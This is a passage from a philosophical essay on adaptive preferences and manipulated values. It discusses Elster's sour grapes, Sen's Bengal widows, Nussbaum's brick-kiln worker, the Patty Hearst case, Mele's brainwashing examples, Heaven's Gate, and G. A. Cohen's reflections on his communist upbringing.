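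A ministry that sets out to change students' minds may not influence them more than a market or a family that changes them in passing, though many people would object to the ministry more. Bowles thinks that, where researchers have evidence, other influences look at least as powerful as indoctrination and advertising. East Germans experienced both kinds of influence, since they learned Marxism at school and also got used to a state that provided for them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln could not separate these effects, and a retired machinist in Leipzig who wants the state to guarantee her pension probably can't tell which of them shaped her view.

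Leaving children's values to chance also has critics. *Curriculum and Ideology*, a set of slides on the Chinese research by Cantoni, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), quotes the passage in Plato's *Republic* where Socrates asks, expecting a no, whether children should hear "casual tales which may be devised by casual persons". When the economist Chris Blattman told his readers about the Chinese study, he wrote that before disapproving they should consider that China was only refining what American and European schools had done for decades or longer.

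Blattman is right that every education shapes values. Even a school that avoided all politics would teach children something about obedience and competition. But this doesn't make every education equally acceptable.

Hayek's concession to Galbraith suggests that whether an interested party could determine what people want is a better criterion than whether the influence was deliberate. The Chinese government was an interested party, since it would have liked students to trust officials whether or not the officials deserved it. But it was far from determining students' views, if the typical persuasion rate was only 8%. Parents also have an interest in their children's values, and often have more influence than a textbook. But parents disagree with one another, and their children meet others who were raised differently. The politics textbooks were the same in every province except Shanghai,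 so a student's classmates could do less to correct their influence.

One advantage of deliberate influence is that people can find out what it was intended to do. Voters in a democracy can read a curriculum and elect a government that will change it, but nobody drafts or votes on the way a labour market changes people's values. Chinese students cannot vote to change their curriculum, although Cantoni and colleagues point out that they know the Party has political motives for what it teaches and can find other views online. The new textbooks still changed their attitudes, and a student can know that textbooks are political without realising that her own trust in local officials came from one.

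## Preferences adapted to deprivation, from Aesop's fox to Sen's widows

A state can change what people want by teaching them or by leaving them few options. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers and economists call a preference adaptive if a person formed or changed it because her options were restricted.

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, made Aesop's fox the standard example of adapted preferences. Elster used the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a farmer fenced off the vineyard, the fox would lose nothing by this standard, since he already thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot have them. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of justice when a restriction may have produced those wants.

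### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster objected to only some adjustments to circumstances. A woman who cannot afford to live in the city might set out to enjoy the country by planting a garden and learning the names of the birds. Elster called this character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her wants to fit what she can have. In adaptive preference formation, her wants change without her noticing. According to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Elster also thought that people whose preferences adapt this way usually lower their opinion of what they cannot have, often by more than they need to, while planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have.

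People can't easily notice their own preferences adapting, so Elster proposed an indirect check. In a passage quoted by Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, he argued that if someone wants to do a thing, and is free to do it and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her want. A woman who likes staying at home passes if she could go out whenever she pleased. If the law forbids her to go out, she doesn't pass, but she may simply dislike crowds. So failing the check does not show that a want is adaptive. Passing may not rule it out either, because wants can outlast the restrictions that produced them. Many East Germans still favoured state provision years after reunification had given them alternatives.

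Nussbaum objects that Elster's account makes harmless adjustments look suspect. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and many short people once hoped to play professional basketball. She and they gave up these hopes because they could not fulfil them, without deliberately planning to, and are probably better off. Elster suggested measuring a person's autonomy by the number of things she wants to do but is not free to do. Still longing to fly like a bird would raise an adult's score on that measure.

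### Widows in Bengal and a brick-kiln worker

The economist Amartya Sen was also interested in people who had never had much to give up. Nussbaum reports his figures from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent", the more subjective word. Yet widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that utilitarian calculations misrepresent their welfare because they rely on this distorted measure.

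The inference that these widows were ill depends on wider evidence that Indian widows are worse off than widowers, because the percentages alone do not show it. James, Sadhu and Bloom (2025) still find this pattern in *Widowhood, gender and disadvantage in India*. Some of the women may also have been unwilling to complain to a stranger, or may have thought that "ill" meant unable to get out of bed. On any of these explanations, their answers would be a poor guide to their health.

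But someone who says she is well may still want to be healthier. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) mentions evidence that people with permanent colostomy bags report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than people with temporary bags, but would still prefer to live without one. Similarly, a Bengali widow might have called herself well and still been glad to see a doctor. So Sen's figures count directly against measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are, but they count against a current-values standard only if the widows had also come to care less about their health, which the figures do not show.

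Nussbaum's account of Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln, is closer to a case of altered values. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain or think this wrong, because she saw it as how things were and would be. She was not submissive about everything, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity.

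Nussbaum contrasts Jayamma with Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti always thought the violence was bad, but believed that women had to put up with it. In Nussbaum's view, a person in such a position has to learn first that her situation is bad and then that she has a right to a better one. Vasanti lacked only the second idea, while Jayamma lacked both.

Nussbaum met a group of women in the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They had become more discontented, so an official who judged the programme by satisfaction might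 have called it a failure, although the women were pleased with the changes and did not want to go back.

Nussbaum concludes that existing preferences are a bad foundation for basic political principles. If a government takes Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay as given, it has no reason to change her pay. Nussbaum and Sen prefer to judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good, which she calls platonism. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back. Because her goal is capability, she thinks the state should make sure that people can eat well but leave them free to fast.

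### Preferred to what?

Enoch argues that we need to know which alternatives a person is ranking before we call her preference adaptive. He imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not changed, so she has not adapted in any interesting sense. She would have an adaptive preference if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

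The same question applies to Jayamma. If she merely preferred low wages to no wages, she was making the best of bad options, as most people would. Her preference was adaptive if she would not have wanted equal pay even if it had been available. Nussbaum's description suggests something in between, since Jayamma did not spend time yearning for another arrangement, but we do not know what she would have said if the owner had offered her one.

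Consent has the same limits. Enoch discusses a Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife because her community would otherwise leave her unmarried and stigmatised. She has consented to this marriage over no marriage, but not to having only those two options.

### Autonomy, content and injustice

Suppose that Jayamma really would not have cared about equal pay. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would be wrong with her preference.

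Elster thought that adaptation undermines autonomy, but Colburn finds his explanation incomplete. Unconscious change can't be enough to undermine autonomy, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for sleep at the end of the day. Colburn thinks the problem is covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only while she is unaware of it. If the fox realised that he thinks the grapes are sour only because they are out of reach, he could not go on thinking so for that reason. Colburn compares this with subliminal advertising, in which a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. A customer who buys a tub because of the pictures thinks she is responding to the merits of ice cream. Character planning is never covert in this sense, since the planner knows why she is changing.

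It is hard to say whether Jayamma fails this test. If she did not complain because complaining would achieve nothing, she could have said so openly and still kept quiet, so nothing covert influenced her. If she thought her wages fair only because thinking otherwise would have hurt too much, the influence was covert. But perhaps she had never heard anyone suggest that women should earn as much as men. She could have learned that this explained her attitude and still not have minded her pay. An observer would have to know a lot about her psychology to choose between these accounts.

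Nussbaum's own diagnosis requires less knowledge of this kind, because it concerns the content of the preference. The short basketball fan and Jayamma both did without something that was out of reach. But nobody has a right to a basketball career, while Nussbaum thinks everyone has a right to equal treatment at work. She therefore faults Jayamma's preference for leading Jayamma to accept unequal treatment.

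Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) also starts from human flourishing. Khader calls a person's preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and they would probably give it up in better ones. She does not think such a person must lack autonomy. A woman who eats last may be trading food for standing in her family, and may understand the trade very well.

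Enoch has two objections to using a preference's content to judge whether it is autonomous. First, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be fully that person's own. Second, a preference with bad content can be autonomous. He imagines two women who go hungry so that their husbands can overeat. One lives in a society that expects this of wives. The other lives where nobody expects it and acts purely out of love. The second woman may be making a mistake, but her preference still seems autonomous.

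These are good objections to a theory of autonomy, but they matter less to Nussbaum, who asks whether a government should rely on Jayamma's acceptance when it sets basic principles. Her theory is more vulnerable to disagreement about which goods belong on the list.

According to Enoch, the two hungry women differ in that injustice shaped the first woman's preference. He distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. A person has *non-alienation* to the extent that her own deep commitments determine what happens in her life. She has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it. The two can conflict. If a friend throws away a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes, the smoker's life may fit his commitments better, but he has lost the last word on whether to smoke.

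Enoch argues that a preference does not express non-alienation if an injustice against the person shaped it in the right sort of way. This holds even if she wholeheartedly endorses the preference, since her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. Enoch includes the condition "in the right sort of way" to allow for cases like a kidnap victim who learns to love the piano because there was one in the room. He thinks her love of music can still be her own. How much an injustice undermines non-alienation depends on how serious it was and how large a part it played in shaping the preference. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands where it came from.

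On this account, Jayamma's acceptance of her wages was not fully her own, because unjust treatment produced it. But she still had sovereignty over whether to work at the kiln. An official who barred women from the kiln for their own good would have overridden her, and might have taken away her best job. Enoch thinks one important reason against interfering, respect for non-alienation, weakens or disappears in such cases. But that doesn't give anyone a reason to interfere, and there may be other reasons not to, such as the risk of making things worse.

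Enoch's theory explains why people object more to oppression than to bad luck, but it is less useful for measuring welfare. Suppose two villages have gone hungry for so long that the people no longer complain, one because of drought and the other because a landlord takes the harvest. Enoch's theory might imply that only the people in the second village lack autonomy. But an aid worker trying to find out who needs food should be equally wary in both villages when people say they are content.

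Enoch doubts that supporters of the current-values standard can repair it by ignoring preferences with unjust causes. If a preference is like an itch, its history does not matter, because an itch is worth scratching wherever it came from. If preferences are responses to reasons, their history can matter more. But then some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them, and it is no longer clear why welfare should consist in satisfying preferences.

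### Is adaptation the problem?

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that a person can tell these from the bad ones by whether she would endorse them on reflection. This test gives the right result for the failed opera singer who is glad to be a philosopher. It also respects people who have thought about their circumstances and made peace with them.

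Enoch agrees that adapting is often sensible, but he thinks it is usually also irrational in some way. If someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to try to believe it but no evidence that it's true. Likewise, the fox has a good reason to stop wanting the grapes, but that reason has nothing to do with how they taste. Enoch doesn't think this makes the preference any less the fox's own.

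The harder problem for Bruckner is that someone can endorse a preference because she has never heard of an alternative. The women in Andhra Pradesh might have endorsed their way of life if someone had asked them to reflect on it before the programme. Bruckner could reply that reflection needs adequate information, but then much depends on who decides what information is adequate.

Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that if the typical examples are problematic, the reason cannot be that the preferences are adaptive. The opera singer's case supports him, since she adapted and nothing seems to have gone wrong. If Jayamma's case is worse, some other fact must explain why, such as the injustice of her pay. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some people who adapt make a distinctive mistake by changing the meaning of the reasons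 behind their new preference. For example, a worker might decide that her job is "secure" after redefining the word to mean that she hasn't lost it yet. This may show that some adaptation is irrational, but Jayamma need not have made that mistake.

Dorsey seems right that adaptation does not make a preference bad, but it can make a preference, or a report of satisfaction, bad evidence. A thermometer that drifted back to 20 degrees in every room would be useless for finding out which rooms were cold, even if it was in a room that really was at 20 degrees. If people's satisfaction adjusts to whatever they have, we learn little from a high score about what they have. This is enough for Sen's argument about the widows, which doesn't require that anything was wrong with the widows themselves.

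The argument can also do harm. In "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes considers disabled people who say that their disability does not make their lives worse. Others often dismiss this as adaptation to misfortune. Barnes objects that this dismissal assumes what it needs to prove, because only someone who already thinks disability is bad for people will treat a disabled person's contentment as a distortion. People in a hostile town could use the same reasoning to dismiss a gay man who says he is happy to be gay.

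This is a serious problem for content-based theories, since most of the people who write lists of central goods are not disabled. It is a smaller problem for Enoch's theory, but still a problem, because disabled people do suffer injustice and someone might blame their contentment on it. Enoch would need to show that the injustice itself had shaped their attitude. A blind woman may be content because she enjoys her life, and still resent the employers who turned her down.

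A blind person's case also differs from Jayamma's in who has the relevant experience. John Stuart Mill thought it important that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty. Someone who went blind at thirty has experienced both sight and blindness, while most of the people who doubt her have experienced only one. The women in Andhra Pradesh had also tried both ways of life when they told Nussbaum that they would not go back. Jayamma had known only one pay scale. Someone blind from birth has also known only one condition, but so has the sighted person who contradicts her.

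### What a contented answer is evidence of

Suppose an aid worker visits a kiln like Jayamma's, and most of the women tell her they are satisfied with their pay. She can infer that they are probably not in great distress about it, although some may be afraid the owner will hear them. She also has good reason not to take the work away, since it may be the best they can get.

She can't conclude from the women's answer that the pay is fair or enough to live on. She can check both by comparing their pay with the men's and with the price of food, and an official worried about malnutrition can weigh the women as well as ask how they feel. Their answer also doesn't show that they would turn down equal pay, because nobody has offered it. To find out, she should ask what they would choose if the owner paid everyone the same and no one lost her job as a result.

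It would also be wrong to infer that the women cannot judge their own interests. Enoch stresses that lacking this kind of autonomy is no insult to a person's agency, and that the fault lies in her situation or in those who put her there. The aid worker often cannot tell whether a particular woman has adapted or is making a shrewd choice among bad options, and Enoch warns that asking the questions needed to find out may itself be wrong.

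She may not need to find out. If she can persuade the owner to pay women the same as men for a year, she can then ask them whether they would go back to the old rate. By then they may have adapted to the higher wage, but they will have lived on both wages.

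## Patty Hearst and values produced by coercion

The owner of Jayamma's kiln could underpay her without trying to change her values, but Patricia Hearst's kidnappers apparently wanted to convert her. On 4 February 1974, according to the FBI's *Patty Hearst Kidnapping*, armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army (SLA), a small revolutionary group, burst into a flat in Berkeley, California. They abducted Hearst, a 19-year-old student and granddaughter of the newspaper magnate William Randolph Hearst. They held her in a closet for 57 days and raped her repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carter Pushes for Pardon of Heiress Hearst*.

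On 3 April the SLA released a tape on which Hearst said she had joined its fight and taken a new name. On tape that month she also called the idea that anyone had brainwashed her "ridiculous to the point of being beyond belief", according to TIME's *Is Brainwashing an Excuse?* On 15 April, bank cameras filmed her carrying an assault rifle while the SLA robbed a San Francisco bank.

A month later she fired an automatic rifle at a Los Angeles shop so that a companion caught shoplifting could get away. The group kidnapped a man that day and took his van. According to *United States v. Hearst* (1977), the Ninth Circuit's judgment on her later appeal, he testified that Hearst could have escaped or given him a message while her companions were outside the van, but did neither. The FBI arrested her in September 1975.

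### What the jury had to decide

Hearst claimed duress at her trial for bank robbery. Duress excuses a person who commits a crime because she reasonably believes someone will otherwise kill or seriously injure her. Hearst testified that the SLA had threatened to kill her unless she took part, and had later convinced her that the FBI wanted to kill her too.

The prosecution tried to exclude psychiatric evidence, but the trial judge in *United States v. Hearst*, Oliver Carter (1976), let psychiatrists testify on whether Hearst's captivity and treatment could have deprived her of the intent that the crime required. TIME's *Battle over Patty's Mind* reports that Louis West, for the defence, called her case a classic example of "coercive persuasion", in which she had to win her captors' acceptance or die. The prosecution's psychiatrists thought she had been dissatisfied with her life before the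 kidnapping. One of them, Harry Kozol, called her a rebel in search of a cause.

The defence's two explanations do not fit together well. If Hearst robbed the bank because the SLA would otherwise have shot her, her values need not have changed. If coercive persuasion had converted her, she might have taken part without any threat. A frightened captive reading a script, a convert and a willing recruit could all have said the same things, so the tapes don't show which she was. According to TIME, the defence planned to argue that her denial of brainwashing was itself a product of brainwashing. That may be true, but by this reasoning nothing she said in captivity could be evidence that she had joined freely.

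The jury convicted her, the judge sentenced her to seven years, and the appeal failed. In January 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut the sentence to two years, four months and ten days (White House, 1979), and she left prison that week. President Bill Clinton pardoned her on 20 January 2001, according to the Clinton Library. The dispute about what had happened continued. In the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Pardons McDougal and Hearst but Not Milken*, former SLA member Sara Jane Olson said the pardon did not make Hearst's story true.

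Carter's stated reason was that Hearst would not have taken part in the crimes if the SLA had not kidnapped and degraded her. The prosecutors could have agreed, since nobody suggested that she was planning to rob banks before February 1974. But outside causes can't be enough to excuse a crime. *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* (2018) cites a dispute from the years after the trial, in which the legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed a defence for victims of coercive persuasion. Joshua Dressler objected that it would push the law toward determinism. If juries had to acquit whenever outside events had caused a defendant's criminal values, they would have to acquit almost everyone.

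We cannot tell whether Hearst changed her values or acted a part to stay alive. But even if she sincerely believed in the SLA's revolution by the day of the robbery, it is unclear whether that belief would have been her own value or only her captors'.

### Endorsement and the thorough manipulator

Frankfurt's test is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, so Hearst's desire to help the SLA could have been her own. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, explains that Frankfurt calls desires to do things first-order and desires about one's own desires second-order. Frankfurt later added that a person must have no reservations about the desire and that it must fit reasonably well with the rest of her psychology. If it does, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele, 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). On this view, Hearst's revolutionary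 values were hers if she was wholehearted, but not if she was privately ashamed of wanting to help the SLA.

A thorough manipulator, like the state broadcaster's propaganda, can produce the second-order desire as well. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argued that conditioning could give someone a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, that was entirely the work of other people. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, similarly argued that appealing to higher-order desires never guarantees autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those too. Frankfurt answered worries about an endless series of levels by saying that a decisive commitment settles the question at all of them, but brainwashers could implant that commitment too.

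Alfred Mele designed an example that specifies what the victim really feels. Talbert (2009) retells it in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Ann is a very productive philosopher who developed her own devotion to work. Her colleague Beth produces less, and their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values. When Beth reflects on her new values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly.

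Ann and Beth now have the same relevant values and the same attitudes toward them, so a test based only on a person's present psychology must give the same answer for both. Mele thinks the answers should differ, because Ann governs her own life while the dean has seized control of the direction of Beth's. If he is right, whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to have them.

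A defender of Frankfurt could suggest that Ann and Beth differ in the present in a less obvious way, perhaps because Beth cannot criticise her new values as Ann can criticise hers. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) argues that the brainwashers don't have to damage Beth's ability to reflect. They can instead make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else, as many people do with their deepest values.

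### Christman's and Mele's historical conditions

Christman thought that nobody is self-made, so his conditions for autonomy concern how a person responds to the process that is shaping her, not whether she created her own values. Mele (1993) quotes the conditions in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must be free of self-deception and at least minimally rational, which for Christman mainly meant that her beliefs did not obviously contradict one another.

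Beth fails if she would have fought the brainwashers had she known about them, which seems likely. Anna, the schoolteacher who became a patriot by reading history and arguing with a colleague, passes. Hearst probably fails even if she eventually stopped resisting, since weeks of abuse in a closet would inhibit almost anyone's reflection. This verdict is more plausible than Frankfurt's, and it avoids Dressler's problem because it doesn't imply that causes in general undermine ownership.

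Mele's main objection was that a person can acquire a desire in an acceptable way and later lose control of it. In his example, Alice, an addiction researcher, decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so she can study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and rationally decides to get rid of the desire, but she can't. She satisfied Christman's conditions while the desire was developing, but she no longer controls it. Mele proposed adding that a person must either be able to get rid of a desire or not rationally judge it best to do so.

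Christman had already told Mele privately that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well as the past. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the theory from desires to values and character traits, and admitted that two problems remained. One is that irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done in an imagined situation. Beth might have let the brainwashers continue only because she had quarrelled with her family that week. The other is that someone may love the result of a process she hated, like Christman's example of a pianist who loves being able to play but detested her old teacher's methods.

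He later considered the test mentioned near the start, whether a person would reject the value now if she reflected on how she acquired it. The test works in the pianist's case, but Weimer objects that it does not distinguish psychological twins like Ann and Beth, since Beth would judge the dean's plot by the values he gave her.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele focused on how manipulators affect a person's control. According to Weimer, he argued that a person does not possess a value autonomously if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she cannot in practice shed it. He allowed exceptions if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if her other attitudes, now or earlier, would support her identifying with the value. Attitudes that the manipulators had implanted in the same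 way would not count.

This condition works well for Beth but is harder to apply to Hearst. The SLA interrogated and lectured her, and a person who hears an argument and accepts it has used her capacities. But fear may have made her accept the SLA's values with little use of those capacities. She did not keep the values for life, since after prison she married a former bodyguard and raised two daughters. But she may have had no practical way to shed them while she was hiding with the people who taught them to her. If, as Kozol testified, Hearst was looking for something to rebel against before the kidnapping, Mele's exception for earlier attitudes might apply to her, though wanting to rebel against rich parents is different from wanting to join an armed revolution.

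### Agents without a past

If history matters to whether an agent's values are her own, she might need a past of the right kind, or she might only need to lack a past of the wrong kind. To choose between these views, Mele considers an "instant agent", Athena, who appears by magic with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values, all of which she can shed. Mele argues that, if such a being is possible, her values can be autonomously her own.

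Mele also imagines technicians who grow an unconscious human body and then give it the complete psychology of a normal adult, including false memories. This "minuteling" can live for no more than a minute, during which it faces an important moral decision. Mele is undecided about whether it would be responsible for its choice, so he doesn't claim that every responsible agent must have a past.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more. They think an agent becomes responsible partly by coming to see herself as a fair target for attitudes like gratitude and resentment, and that she must base this view on her own evidence. Mele replies with the example of Phil, who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody is a fair target for such attitudes. Brain surgery gives him the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does,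 and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit just because surgeons gave him the belief.

Mele therefore requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of history. The central case in his recent work on responsibility is a woman who spent years making herself kind and wakes one morning with a killer's values. In his view, she is not responsible for acting on them, because manipulators replaced long-standing values for which she was responsible and left her none of her own with which to resist. Athena has lost no such values. But parents, and anyone else who shapes a person from the very beginning, don't replace long-standing values either.

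### Children and the first values

Mickey, another of Mele's characters, is a kind little boy who is about to perform the first action for which he might be morally responsible. Mike is a rascal, but manipulators replace his values with Mickey's while he sleeps. The next day both boys are kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly inclined to deny that Mike is responsible for his kindness. But Mele's condition about long-standing values doesn't explain why Mike wouldn't be responsible, since neither boy has had time to develop such values.

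Michael McKenna thinks the boys are equally responsible. Neither controlled the values he started with, so both got them by luck. He suggests that how young children acquire their first values doesn't matter, but the content does, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

Mele responds by reversing the example. If manipulators gave Mickey the rascal's values and he then hurt a playmate, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions, so he had some control over the values he lost. The new values were also very different from his old ones, and without them he probably would not have been unkind.

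Mickey does seem to have lost something. But on this reasoning, manipulation is less objectionable the earlier it begins, because there are fewer values to displace. Yet most people would think it worse to indoctrinate a four-year-old than a middle-aged adult.

Adults who had terrible childhoods raise the same difficulty. Talbert discusses Robert Harris, a murderer whose childhood abuse makes people less sure how to respond to his crimes, and Susan Wolf's fictional character JoJo. JoJo's father, a vicious dictator, raises him to share his values, and JoJo grows up unable to see that his own cruelty is wrong. Wolf thinks this inability excuses him, and his past only explains how he came to have it. Mele's condition about replaced values covers neither man, but his earlier condition about bypassing might, since he allowed that the capacities bypassed could be modest. We would then need to know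 how much control a five-year-old has over his values, and whether beatings bypass it in a way that ordinary scolding does not.

### Replies from those who think history does not matter

Cyr argues that childhood undermines the whole case for a historical condition. Everyone's first free action comes from a character she did not control. If ordinary people are ever free, freedom can't require control over one's character, so Beth's lack of control over hers does not make her unfree. This objection is strong against anyone who requires a past of the right kind, but weaker against Mele, who can reply, as Copp does about upbringing, that a newborn has no control for anyone to override.

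Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion by considering the people Beth might harm. Suppose her new zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately to hold back Ann's research. Talbert sees blame as a response to the ill will or contempt that a person shows toward others, and Beth's act clearly shows it. Telling Ann that she may not blame Beth would mean asking her to treat the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal. Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after the brainwashing without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. Mele sometimes says only that a manipulated person escapes blame "for a time", but Talbert asks what would change later, since Beth is already a sophisticated adult.

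Talbert's argument about Ann explains persuasively why she would be angry. But even if Beth's new values are her own in the sense that they explain how she treats people, they may not be a good guide to what others should do for her. Suppose doctors could restore her old values. She would refuse consent because her present values would make this a disaster, though before the brainwashing she would probably have begged them to do it. A standard based on her current values supports her refusal, but it also counts the dean's plot as a success if she now gets more of what she wants. Mele's condition gives the doctors a reason to doubt the refusal, although it doesn't follow that they may operate without her agreement. After ten years, with friends and work she chose using the new values, the case for restoring the old ones would be much weaker.

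The kidnapping was also a serious injustice, so on Enoch's account it could undermine Hearst's ownership of her new values even if she endorsed them.

### Cults and confidence in one's own judgment

Real indoctrination is slower than Beth's and easier to resist. *Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) examines Heaven's Gate, an American cult whose members hoped to leave their humanity behind and travel to heaven by spaceship. Thirty-nine members eventually killed themselves. Before that, in 1994 and 1995, several of the men had themselves castrated to get rid of sexual desire, and they were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one man found no psychosis and judged his wish authentic and long-standing. These men seem to have satisfied Frankfurt's test.

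Members had a notebook that specified how to do every task, including how large to make the pancakes and how to cut them. They took similar new names, wore the same clothes and practised speaking in the same flat voice. When they went out, a partner supervised their phone calls and conversations. Metz argues that this regime taught them to stop thinking of themselves as able to make decisions. They also came to want no preferences of their own, so their second-order desires supported their loss of independence.

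Unlike a former cult member, Beth still trusts her judgment and can form new preferences, so restoring her old values would repair what the brainwashers did. The former cult member must also relearn how to decide things for herself. Metz cites evidence that a secret friendship by phone, or even listening to forbidden music, can help someone begin to do this. Some abusive partners do similar harm by "gaslighting", or persuading a victim that she is too irrational to trust her own judgment.

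Metz relies heavily on former members' testimony, and scholars of religion disagree about whether "brainwashing" is the right word. The research Metz cites suggests that brainwashing mainly keeps existing members from leaving, and does not instantly create converts. Many people left Heaven's Gate, and the group gave some of them money for the journey home. Those who stayed were therefore partly self-selected, like the police recruits, and some may have distrusted their own judgment before they joined.

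Gradual change is also a problem for Christman's original test. One former member of another cult recalled giving up her old self so slowly that she never noticed. She might have accepted each small step even if she had paid attention to it, but refused if she had seen where the steps were leading. The test's result therefore depends on whether "the process" means one step or all of them. Applying the test to the whole process seems better, but few people could foresee the whole of any education, even a good one.

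Cults are weaker evidence than the case of Ann and Beth for the view that history itself matters. The members' lost confidence is part of their present psychology, so Frankfurt's defenders could add a requirement that people trust their own judgment. But cults are much better evidence that people can sincerely endorse values after a process that has badly damaged their ability to assess those values.

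### Ordinary upbringing

Parents also control small details of their children's lives, reward and punish them, limit what they hear, and teach them values long before the children can evaluate those values. Metz argues that ordinary moral education differs because it teaches children to see themselves as responsible for what they do. Parents treat a child as slightly more capable than she is, and gradually leave more decisions to her. A cult takes adults who could already decide for themselves, treats them as less capable than they are, and makes more and more of their decisions for them.

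Strict discipline alone doesn't make a group resemble Heaven's Gate. Metz points out that most modern armies expect soldiers to refuse illegal orders and to solve problems when their officers are absent. A nun can vow obedience and still form her own opinion of her convent's plans.

It also doesn't matter much that someone can't imagine giving up a value. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his beliefs, yet few people would conclude that those beliefs were not his own. Weimer suggests asking what Luther would have done with reliable evidence that someone had forged the biblical passages he relied on. If he could not have taken it seriously, or could not have changed his views in response, we should start to doubt that he controlled them.

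Many people with ordinary upbringings would do badly on this test for at least some of their values. Metz accepts that the damage comes in degrees and may affect only part of a person's life. A woman from a strict religious family might choose her own career and argue confidently with her landlord, yet feel sick with guilt whenever she doubts scripture. The guilt may keep her from considering evidence she would weigh easily on any other subject. But a woman whose parents taught her to be honest may also feel sick at the thought of lying, and nobody has said exactly how much guilt it takes before a value stops being one's own.

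## G. A. Cohen's upbringing and whether a value's origin is a reason to doubt it

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was able to examine his upbringing closely, which is hardly possible for a woman who feels sick with guilt whenever she doubts scripture. He grew up in the communist movement in a working-class Jewish neighbourhood of Montreal, singing political hymns, some set to the tunes of Christian gospel songs. As an adult he was still an uncompromising egalitarian. He knew that he held this view because others had instilled it in him, and he was not sure he was entitled to keep it. If he had grown up in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city, he might have learned milder views with equally good arguments behind them.

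Cohen described the problem in "Paradoxes of Conviction," the first of his Gifford Lectures, which he published as *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). His egalitarianism was stable, and few people would say it was not his own, but he wanted to know whether it was correct. He found it easier to accept that the past shapes our feelings than that it shapes our beliefs. Someone who loves the songs of her childhood does not usually think that people who prefer other songs are mistaken, but an egalitarian does think that people who are comfortable with inequality are mistaken.

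### The twins and the two universities

Cohen imagined identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but neither persuades the other, because each has heard the other's arguments before and learned how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions too. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to hold their beliefs as they had before. He also thought it should make no difference whether the twin is real, and he applied this to his own belief in equality. He had no long-lost brother who was untroubled by inequality, but he could easily imagine one.

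Cohen was disturbed that only their upbringing explained the difference between the twins. He did not mean that such people believe without reasons, and both twins may have thought hard about their faith. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round is in a better position. She would have thought it flat if her parents had taught her so, but she can point to overwhelming evidence that a flat-earther lacks.

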